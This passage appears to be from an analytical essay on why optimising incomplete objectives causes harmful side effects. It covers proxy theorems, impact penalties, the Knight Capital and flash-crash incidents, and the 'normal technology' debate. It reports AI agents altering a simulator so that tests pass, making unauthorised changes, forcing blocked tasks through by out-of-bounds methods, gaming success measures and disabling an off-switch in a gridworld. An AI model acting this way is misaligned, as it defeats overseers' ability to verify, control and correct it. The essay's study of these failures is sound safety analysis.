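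If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. If some fish were left, the robot could raise its score by sacrificing a few and using the freed resources to produce slightly more electricity, so the state would not be final. Such a final state may be acceptable if people can tolerate the lowest levels of the omitted attributes.

The main theorem identifies when they can't. For any level of utility $u$, take all the possible states that are at least that good:

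$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

The theorem requires this set to be compact for every $u$. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has true utility below $u$. If this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility down to $u$ or lower, however low $u$ is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the sets aren't all compact, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

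In simple cases, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, provided that the extra value people get from an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The proof also assumes that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. So the tendency to tire of things, which makes people moderate in their own pursuits, also means that a machine harms them when it pursues one of their goals without limit.

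A small example shows how the loss grows. Suppose people value electricity $a$ and fish $b$, and the river can supply ten units of the two together:

$$U = \ln a + \ln b, \qquad a + b = 10$$

The logarithm gives diminishing returns. It also falls without limit as either quantity approaches zero, which has the same effect as a very low floor. The proxy rewards only $a$.

| Electricity $a$ | Fish $b$ | True value | Loss compared with the best split |
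|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.02 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.23 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 5.52 |

A moderate push from 5 to 7 raises the proxy by 40% and lowers the true value by about 5%. The push from 9 to 9.9 raises the proxy by only 10% but eliminates all the remaining true value. If every actor in history had stopped between 5 and 7, the record would show almost no loss.

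A careful historian might notice that the small losses follow a curve and extrapolate it. If $x$ is the distance from the best split, the exact loss is

$$-\ln\left(1 - \frac{x^2}{25}\right)$$

which is close to $x^2/25$ when $x$ is small. Extending the simple curve to $x = 4.9$ predicts a loss of 0.96, but the actual loss is 3.23. More observations between 5 and 7 would hardly help, because the two curves are nearly the same there.

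Optimizing an incomplete objective can even improve outcomes at first, so people who judged a system by its early record would want to continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, for illustration, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each and the other two at 1, so utility starts at 16. Utility can rise as high as 20, when all four reach 5, but it falls to 14.1 by the time the proxy reaches its maximum, with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 and the others at zero.

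With a floor of zero, the website ends up worse than it began but not ruined. The same is true of the river if its value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ instead of $\ln a + \ln b$. The best split is then worth 4.47, and losing all the fish still leaves 3.16. So the theorem predicts disaster only when an objective omits something people can't do without, such as air. People can usually do without a particular fishery, but an objective that omits nearly everything they value will omit some essentials.

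The theorem also assumes that the proxy gives omitted attributes no weight. Suppose an actor maximises $\ln a + w \ln b$, where $w$ is its slight concern for the people who want fish. It leaves them $w/(1+w)$ of the total. With $w$ at 1% and ten units to divide, they get about 0.1, which is as bad as the hard push. If the actor's abilities raise the total to a thousand units, they get 9.9, nearly twice what they had at the best original split. With $w$ at zero, they get nothing, however large the total grows. This supports the claim that slight benevolence could be enough in an actor with vast resources. It also means that having slight concern rather than none matters more than having strong concern rather than slight.

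Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this harm can be avoided in two ways. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, a suitably built proxy rises only when true utility rises. People can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most to them at that moment. Governments did something like this when they made CFC manufacturers take account of ozone. Revision guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for people to react. If the robot might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

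### Small errors and missing pieces

A much more reassuring result applies when the proxy is slightly wrong but never badly wrong. Suppose that in every possible situation $x$ the proxy $\hat{U}$ differs from the true value by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $x^*$ be the situation that is truly best and $\hat{x}$ the one that scores highest on the proxy. Then

$$U(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \hat{U}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{U}(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

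The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because nothing scores higher on the proxy than $\hat{x}$. The loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, however capable the optimiser is. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, people lose at most 0.1.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about omitted values. Leaving $\ln b$ out of the objective causes an error that grows without limit as the fish disappear, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds it. Both results are correct, and people who disagree about AI risk disagree partly about whether training produces bounded or unbounded errors.

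The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is "fragile". If someone specified everything people want except their dislike of boredom, the ideal future might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts essay that this only shows what happens when a component of value is left out entirely. A face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget the dislike of boredom. Developers now train systems on large amounts of data instead of relying on such lists.

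Grace adds that people's values already differ, so a future run by an AI system with slightly unusual values might be no worse than one run by other people. She also expects the gap between learned and intended values to shrink with more data, unless training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share the intended values.

The comparison with faces has a weakness, because drawing a typical face is different from searching for the image that scores highest on a face detector. The highest-scoring image often doesn't look like a face at all. An AI system that imitates what people already do is like one that draws a typical face. But a system that has to cure a disease nobody can cure has no examples to copy, so it has to search for solutions that score highly, and that search also turns up solutions whose high scores are wrong.

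Imagine a system that manages the fishery and receives its reward from underwater cameras. The reward might be accurate to within 0.01 in every situation engineers have checked, but too high by 10 if someone plays the cameras an old recording of healthy fish. If only one situation in a million is like this, it adds 0.00001 to the average error. A weak optimiser would probably never find it, but a strong one might choose it because it scores well. The $2\varepsilon$ result depends on the largest error, while developers mostly measure the average. The experiments on overoptimised reward models suggest that the errors of learned proxies aren't small everywhere, but nothing in them resembled a catastrophe.

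Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences a safe objective would have to contain. They consider objectives that score only outcomes and that people don't revise once the agent knows its surroundings. Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right] \text{ bits}$$

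where $V$ is the value below which a result counts as a catastrophe, and $v$ is roughly the value that comes from optimising an arbitrary objective. The quantity $p$ is the best chance that a capable agent would have of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A small $p$ raises the requirement because people can't just describe one good outcome. They also need to describe alternatives in case that outcome turns out to be out of reach.

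If $V$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Developers already train language models on far more text than that, although only some of it is informative about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, because a single outcome could take terabytes to describe. The theorem is alarming only if they are right, and nobody has measured the real requirement.

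The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how much people hate one famine gives no information about how much they hate another. Human values are not independent in this way. The paper extends the result to groups of outcomes with equal value inside each group, but it still assumes the groups are independent of one another and leaves more realistic forms of generalisation to later work. Learning from examples depends on generalisation, so this is a serious gap in applying the theorem to systems trained that way.

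In the paper's example of a failure, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of outages falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Engineers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but the paper argues that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

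Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poor proxy useful. An agent that acts at random achieves little and does little harm, and one that optimises a little does better. This corresponds to the upper rows of the river table. Humans may have had a good record because their abilities kept them in the range where a poor proxy is still useful, in which case the record doesn't show where that range ends.

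### Pursuing a goal without maximising it

These theorems all concern systems that optimise thoroughly, and real systems may not. Grace points out that perfect maximisation in a complicated world would take more computation than any machine could perform. Every real system therefore falls short of strict maximisation, and she calls such systems pseudo-agents.

She describes a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system much further along keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20°C) by funding research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. People are somewhere in between, and useful AI systems might be less single-minded than people. A household robot could run on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, and keep a house tidy for years without ever looking for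 a new way to do it.

Grace doubts that pressure to become consistent reliably turns inconsistent systems into maximisers. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict in how it treats oranges and pears and fixes it by valuing them equally, its preferences are still circular. She also observes that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, so the market may not reward maximisers either.

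This argument is persuasive about routine work, which is most of what people pay for. Designers can write fixed rules for a robot that tidies a house because they know how to tidy a house, but nobody could write such rules for ending malaria. The danger could come from a few systems with jobs like that, even if nearly all the others were harmless.

Grace also argues that a system has reason to take control of the world only if it cares about results far enough in the future. For example, someone who wants to win a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time earning money for better chess lessons. People often plan a few years ahead but rarely a hundred, so she expects limited demand for AI systems with very long-term goals.

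How reassuring a short horizon is depends on how quickly a system could gain power. If gaining power would take fifty years, a system with a five-year goal has little reason to try, but if it would take six months, five years is long enough. Short horizons also don't protect things that are in the way of the task. A system that must fill a reservoir by Friday can still flood villages to do it. It may even be more careless than a system with a longer horizon, because its objective ignores damage that appears after Friday.

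### Whether language-model agents inherit human restraint

Most current AI agents are built around language models, which first learn by predicting text that people wrote. This training is closer to imitating human behaviour than to maximising an outcome. Marklund and colleagues exclude imitation from their theorem because an imitation objective scores actions directly. A model trained on millions of descriptions of people asking permission, apologising and leaving things as they found them might behave that way itself.

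Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding successful outcomes, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. How much restraint remains presumably depends on how much of this training there is and how strong the penalty is. Some limits on human behavior, such as fatigue, may not transfer at all. A model can learn from text that surveyors get tired after the sixth dam site without getting tired itself.

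The most direct evidence comes from tests that check what else an agent changes while doing an ordinary job. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to agents running on 11 of the most advanced models and counted changes the user had not authorised. Agents made such changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the goal. Ambiguous instructions led to the most damage, but the average was still 8.4% when the instructions were clear and the set-up contained a trap.

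Damage was less common in successful runs than in failed ones. Agents that broke things to succeed would tend to show the opposite pattern. This makes much of the damage look more like clumsiness than ruthlessness, although difficult tasks could cause both failure and damage. The published rates also have no human comparison. Office workers sometimes delete the wrong file too, and without knowing how often, we can't say whether the agents were less careful than people.

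*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies a related problem in coding agents called harmful success, in which an agent completes a harmless request but deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data in the process. The paper warns that completing the task may hide the harm by reassuring users. If so, these agents will have a better reputation than their behaviour warrants, because people rarely look for damage after a job that seems to have gone well.

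How an agent behaves when blocked tells us more about its restraint than its average rate of mistakes does, because a considerate person would stop and ask at that point. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long, realistic computer tasks and checked some of the tasks for side effects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made real progress but often caused harm along the way. When something blocked them, they tended to force the task through by "aggressive or out-of-bounds methods". For example, an agent might extract an application's internal data through the browser's programming interface instead of finding the information on the screen. A lack of restraint explains this pattern better than clumsiness does, because going around a barrier takes skill.

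An agent can stop early for reasons other than restraint. *InferenceBench* (2026) asked agents to make language models run faster within a time limit. In one case, a restart failed because the machine ran out of memory, and the agent ran no further experiments even though it had a working server and plenty of time. Someone who saw only the result could think the agent had settled for good enough. Other agents in the same benchmark gamed the measure of success, so stopping early and pushing too hard can both occur under the same conditions.

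*BioBlue* (2025) tested something closer to human satiety by giving language models long-running tasks in which they had to keep a quantity near a target or balance several goals with diminishing returns. The models often did well at first, then switched to increasing one quantity without limit and seldom recovered. The tasks were simple and artificial, and the models are now several generations old, but the result suggests that a model can understand moderation and still not practise it reliably.

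Most runs by language-model agents in the office tests caused no recorded damage, so on this evidence the agents are very unlike the robot that breaks every vase to save half a second. They seem to have inherited some human habits, but those habits are least dependable when the task is long or something is in the way. Incidents with deployed agents offer a further check on this.

### Writing restraint into the objective

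If training on human text doesn't supply enough restraint, designers could try to add it directly by penalising side effects. The difficulty is doing this without listing them all, since a complete list would make the penalty unnecessary. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for closing off possibilities. Let $R(x; s)$ measure how easily the agent could get from state $x$ to state $s$, from 0 if it is impossible to 1 if the agent is already there. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

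$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set $\mathcal{S}$. In the simplest version, a state counts as 1 if the agent can reach it at all and 0 otherwise. Suppose a room has 1,000 possible arrangements and the vase is whole in 400 of them. Breaking the vase makes those 400 unreachable, so the penalty is 0.4. Breaking a second vase makes more arrangements unreachable, which increases the penalty. An earlier method checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

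The agent's total reward is the reward for the task minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks around a vase but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

A poorly chosen baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent other people's irreversible actions. In one gridworld, agents took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

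Even this baseline can fail. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. A self-driving car compared with that driver could spill coffee over its passengers without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The exact calculation is also impractical outside gridworlds. If a room holds 20 objects and each could be in any of ten places, there are $10^{20}$ arrangements, and the method has to calculate how reachable each one is from every other.

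Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea with a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent has to keep its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals roughly unchanged. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

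$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with a great many possible goals, including goals that have nothing to do with vases as such, and in one gridworld five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. The penalty also applies when an action increases the agent's abilities. Otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off at no cost, since staying on helps with almost every goal.

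The simplest version failed a gridworld test of this, in which the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth one point a step, with each later step counting 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points. Disabling the switch at the first step secures all 250, but doing nothing at that step still leaves 249 within reach, because the agent could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a change of 1 point when the real effect is 250. Predicting the result of several steps of inaction corrects the error, but requires a good model of the world.

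The agent's behavior is also sensitive to the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. In these gridworlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. In the river example, if the proxy is $a$ and the agent is penalized $\lambda$ for each unit of fish lost, each extra unit of electricity adds $1 - \lambda$ to its score. The agent therefore takes the whole river when $\lambda$ is 0.9 and does nothing when it is 1.1. A penalty that rises more steeply as losses grow would stop it partway, but someone has to know roughly how steep to make it.

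*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its strength automatically. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models and other checks. The penalty becomes stronger after each bad outcome and weaker after each acceptable one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets. This method would suit an office assistant that sometimes changes the wrong file, but it is much less suitable for catastrophes, because the penalty becomes stronger only after the harm has happened and someone has noticed it.

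## How speed and social embedding affect correction

To correct a side effect after it has begun, people have to notice the harm, trace it to its cause, agree to act, stop the actor, and repair the damage. In the dam case, the fishers find their nets empty, a biologist connects this with the reservoir, and the villages make the company repair the damage by suing it.

An actor's speed determines how much damage builds up while people work through these steps. Its **social embedding** is how much it depends on other people and must answer to them through norms, law, reputation and trade. This determines who can stop it. The dam company is easy to correct because it acts slowly and needs customers, lenders and a licence.

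### Harm as rate times response time

Suppose an actor causes harm at a steady rate $r$, and people need a time $T$ to notice, trace, agree and stop it. The total harm is

$$H = rT$$

Harm of 1 unit a day with a 30-day response comes to 30 units. If the actor works a thousand times as fast, people have to respond a thousand times as fast to keep the same total, so the 30 days shrink to

$$\frac{30 \times 24 \times 60}{1000} \approx 43 \text{ minutes}$$

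Speeding up one step isn't enough. Suppose people take 12 of the 30 days to notice the harm, 6 to trace it, 11 to agree on what to do and 1 to stop the actor. Perfect monitoring would save the first 12 days, but the remaining 18 days would still allow 18,000 units of harm at a thousand units a day.

Some harm passes a point of no return. If a fishery can recover from the loss of up to 100 units but no more, people save it only if

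$$rT < 100$$

Suppose people need 30 days to stop an actor from destroying a fishery. They can save the fishery from a slow actor that would take 100 days to destroy it, but not from a fast one that would take 2.4 hours. A record of only slow actors would show every fishery recovering, but not how small an increase in speed would make the response too late.

Delay in correction does even more damage when harm spreads by copying itself, as a computer worm does. If a worm does 1 unit of harm on the first day and the daily harm doubles each day, the total after $n$ days is $2^n - 1$ units, which is 1,023 after ten days and more than a billion after thirty.

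A faster actor often doesn't cause harm any faster, contrary to the model's assumption. An engineer who designs dams a thousand times as fast still has to wait for the concrete to set. Slow harm isn't always easier to correct either. CFCs, for example, did damage for decades before anyone noticed. But software that acts on other software has few physical delays, and people have long experience with such software in finance.

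### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had written new code for a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The setting that switched on the new code had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, a technician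 copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth.

When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter. Knight had 212 small orders to fill, and the program kept sending new orders long after it had filled those 212. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

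Knight's staff had several chances to correct the fault. Between about 8 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff almost immediately saw a large position growing in one account, but they took much longer to trace it because that account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen didn't display the account's limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

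Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the problem while orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly, that was roughly $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. That is too little time for a person to step in, but a simple program could have enforced the limit.

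Knight had also had a smaller failure in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders. Rohin Shah's hope that small AI failures will come first and teach people something therefore also depends on people learning the general lesson.

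A defender of the track-record argument can still count this as a success. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted Knight, so the firm responsible bore most of the cost. Some other investors got worse prices that morning and some got better, but the stock market kept operating. The case is also evidence about speed and not about capability, because Knight's software was faulty rather than clever.

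### The flash crash and automatic brakes

Two years earlier, an automatic brake had helped in a larger emergency. On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling because of worries about Greece's debts. A fund manager then used a computer program to sell about $4 billion of futures, contracts whose value in this case followed an index of large American companies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes how share indices already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded.

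High-speed trading programs bought the futures and quickly resold them to one another, so there was a lot of trading but few lasting buyers. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) reports that the market's capacity to absorb further sales fell to about 1% of its level that morning. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore seems to have helped by giving buyers time to return, before anyone had worked out who was selling or why.

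Other automatic pauses made the crash worse. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm but removed a buyer the market needed, and some shares had hardly any buyers left. According to the SEC, more than a quarter of exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share, temporarily lost over half their value. A few traded for a cent or less. Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash* quotes the regulators as saying that none of the market-wide halts took effect.

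The damage was unusually easy to repair because people can reverse a trade by changing a record, which isn't possible with a lost species or a child's exposure to lead. As the market closed that day, the exchanges agreed on a common standard for cancelling trades. FOW reports that they cancelled more than 20,000, although other bad trades stood.

Regulators and exchanges then introduced halts for individual shares. At first, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five. Regulators later also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, and trading stopped for 15 minutes under those rules on each of four days in March 2020.

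A brake shortens the response because people agree in advance on what should trigger it. It also lets them stop the actor first and trace the cause later, which Knight needed to do. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance department concluded after a review that the firm met the rule, but it never considered that the order program itself might malfunction.

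The trading halts worked under favourable conditions. Exchanges measure prices continuously, and all trading in the futures went through a single exchange that could stop it. A five-second pause did little harm, whereas switching off a system that runs an electricity grid could kill people. Many side effects would not trigger an alarm because they affect things that nobody measures continuously, such as children's IQ, which lead lowered.

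The trading programs also did not try to get around the brake. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, point out that an actor optimising under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what the rules allow. They show this for simple optimisation problems and give an informal test for companies. If abolishing a law would raise a company's maximum profit, then the most profitable course under that law was to go right up to the legal limit. Suppose a law lets a dam divert 60% of a river, but the fish can survive a diversion of at most 50%. A half-hearted company might take 40% and do no harm, but a thorough optimiser will take the full 60%.

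LaCroix and Bengio recommend relying more on broad principles, such as a duty to avoid harm, that people interpret case by case. A judge can recognise an evasion that rule-makers didn't foresee, but takes weeks or months to rule on it. An automatic threshold acts within a second but can't recognise any evasion. Automated judges might be both fast and flexible, but their learned standards would be another proxy for what people want.

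### The terms that contracts leave out

People mostly restrain themselves without having to be stopped. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains this restraint by comparing an AI system's reward to a contract. A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one in practice. For example, an agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

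Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some facts. Sometimes people leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later, when they can renegotiate or let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons, and therefore call faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

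They illustrate this with the box-moving robot, which breaks a vase because its reward depends only on boxes. A woman hired to do the same job, under a contract that pays her per box and doesn't mention vases, would walk around a vase in her way. She would assume the contract includes an unwritten term against breaking things, which lawyers call an implied term. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

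$$\text{value of the shortcut} = \text{extra pay} - \text{expected cost of breaking the vase}$$

In an invented example, a person and a robot work under the same written terms, and each can save time worth 5 cents by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. Breaking the vase would cost the person $40 in one way or another, so the shortcut would leave her $39.95 worse off. The robot would bear none of that cost and would gain the full 5 cents.

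Whether it is right to break the vase depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, breaking it may be right. If those people consider the vase sacred, it may be wrong again. A general penalty for changing the world doesn't distinguish between these cases. A person handles them by predicting what the community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to do the same, by learning the norms of whatever community they work in and counting an action as a loss if that community would judge it wrongful.

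Language models can already identify much of what people condemn, because people write a great deal about it. Getting models to give those judgements enough weight is harder, as when models understood moderation but didn't practise it. A system penalised only when people actually condemn its actions has a reason to hide them. The penalty has to depend on whether people would condemn an action if they knew about it. Developers can't easily train this, because they can penalise only the actions they find out about.

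Another precaution comes from the economics of contracts, where Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to teach creative thinking, so a fixed salary can work better. A robot told to get coffee likewise has two tasks, because it must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. If its designers can't measure safety well, they may get better results by rewarding speed less, though the robot will take longer.

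### What holds a person back

The worker's unwritten terms depend on several kinds of restraint, some of which affect an AI system only through its operator, the person or company that runs it.

| Restraint | Effect on a person | Effect on an AI system | Effect on its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Pays for the damage | None directly, as it owns nothing | Strong, up to what the operator can pay |
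| Reputation | Loses work and friends | Its maker may withdraw it | Strong if people can trace the harm |
| Need for others' help | Helpers can refuse | It needs chips, power and access, but copies can replace human helpers | Weaker if AI replaces staff who might refuse |
| Punishment | Fines or prison | Shutdown deters it only if its goals make shutdown costly | Fines or prison |
| Conscience | Guilt, even when nobody is watching | Depends on its training | Works only if the operator knows what the system is doing |

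Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that external penalties would be "difficult to transpose" to AI, but that conscience has a natural equivalent in the loss they propose. The other restraints still apply to operators. Knight bore its own trading losses, so it had a strong financial reason to install a brake, but it didn't. This suggests that liability motivates firms to be careful but doesn't make them competent.

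A firm's ability to pay also limits its liability. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can earn an extra $20 million by using a risky AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 million. If it cares only about money, it will use the system. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk and pay the claim.

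The need for help has restrained people even where law was weak. The Soviet submarine captain in 1962, for example, could not easily act alone. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to shoot. If AI systems replace the officers and soldiers, both the systems and the people who run them will depend on fewer helpers who might refuse.

AI Impacts observes that even particularly evil people usually avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Grace thinks incentives probably restrain a narrower range of values in more capable agents. This seems right for punishment, since a more capable agent is harder to catch, but less clearly right for restraints based on access. Much of a person's power comes from what society allows them to do, such as hold a job, own property or give orders. People could refuse to grant these things to AI systems, and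 Grace expects some reluctance because nobody can easily verify what an AI system values. She suggests that employers may prefer people with good tools for important work, even if an AI agent would do the job slightly better.

This restraint depends on people continuing to refuse access. An assistant that can't open files or send messages is of little use, so users grant permissions one at a time, usually without anyone considering how much access the assistant has in total.

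### Whether AI will spread slowly enough

A defender of the track-record argument can reply that no AI system acts in isolation. Companies build these systems, customers choose them, and courts hear complaints about them, all of which takes time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case of this kind in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than a separate and possibly superintelligent species. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

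Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages in the history of a technology: invention of a method, development of products that use it, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it needs evidence that it is reliable, staff who can work with it, and rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects to unfold over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They also expect controlling AI to become a larger part of people's jobs. The methods they propose include audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers, and giving each system only the access it needs.

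In the model, slow diffusion limits the rate $r$ by keeping down the number of systems that could be causing harm at once. It also gives people time to find problems in a few hospitals before the other thousand adopt the product. The hunters who killed off the mammoths had no such trials to warn them.

However, a system that is adopted slowly can still act quickly. Automated trading took decades to spread through the stock market, and regulators had years to study it, but Knight Capital had only minutes to respond once the fault appeared. Slow adoption gives people time to add safeguards before something goes wrong, but as Knight shows, firms may not use it.

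Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later reply to a critic, they explain that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while their argument about people misusing AI rests on resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They call the alternative, nonproliferation, brittle because it tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands with a single chokepoint, and nothing else stops somebody who gets past it. They also warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

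The essay's reassurance is therefore conditional on people building the defences they need to correct the harm. It both predicts that AI will stay under control and recommends building those defences. Resilience also works best against harm that happens in many places and that people can survive. Backups, for example, protect a hospital from a system that deletes its records, but they wouldn't help if every hospital's backups relied on the same faulty system.

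*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response by the blogger oliviahelens, objects to inferring that AI is "normal" from its gradual effects. Electricity also spread gradually, but it didn't choose its own steps toward a goal. Putting AI in the same reference class as electricity assumes that this difference doesn't matter for control, which is what the two sides disagree about. The objection is stronger against predictions about very capable systems than against the advice, since audits and circuit breakers are useful on either view.

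### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

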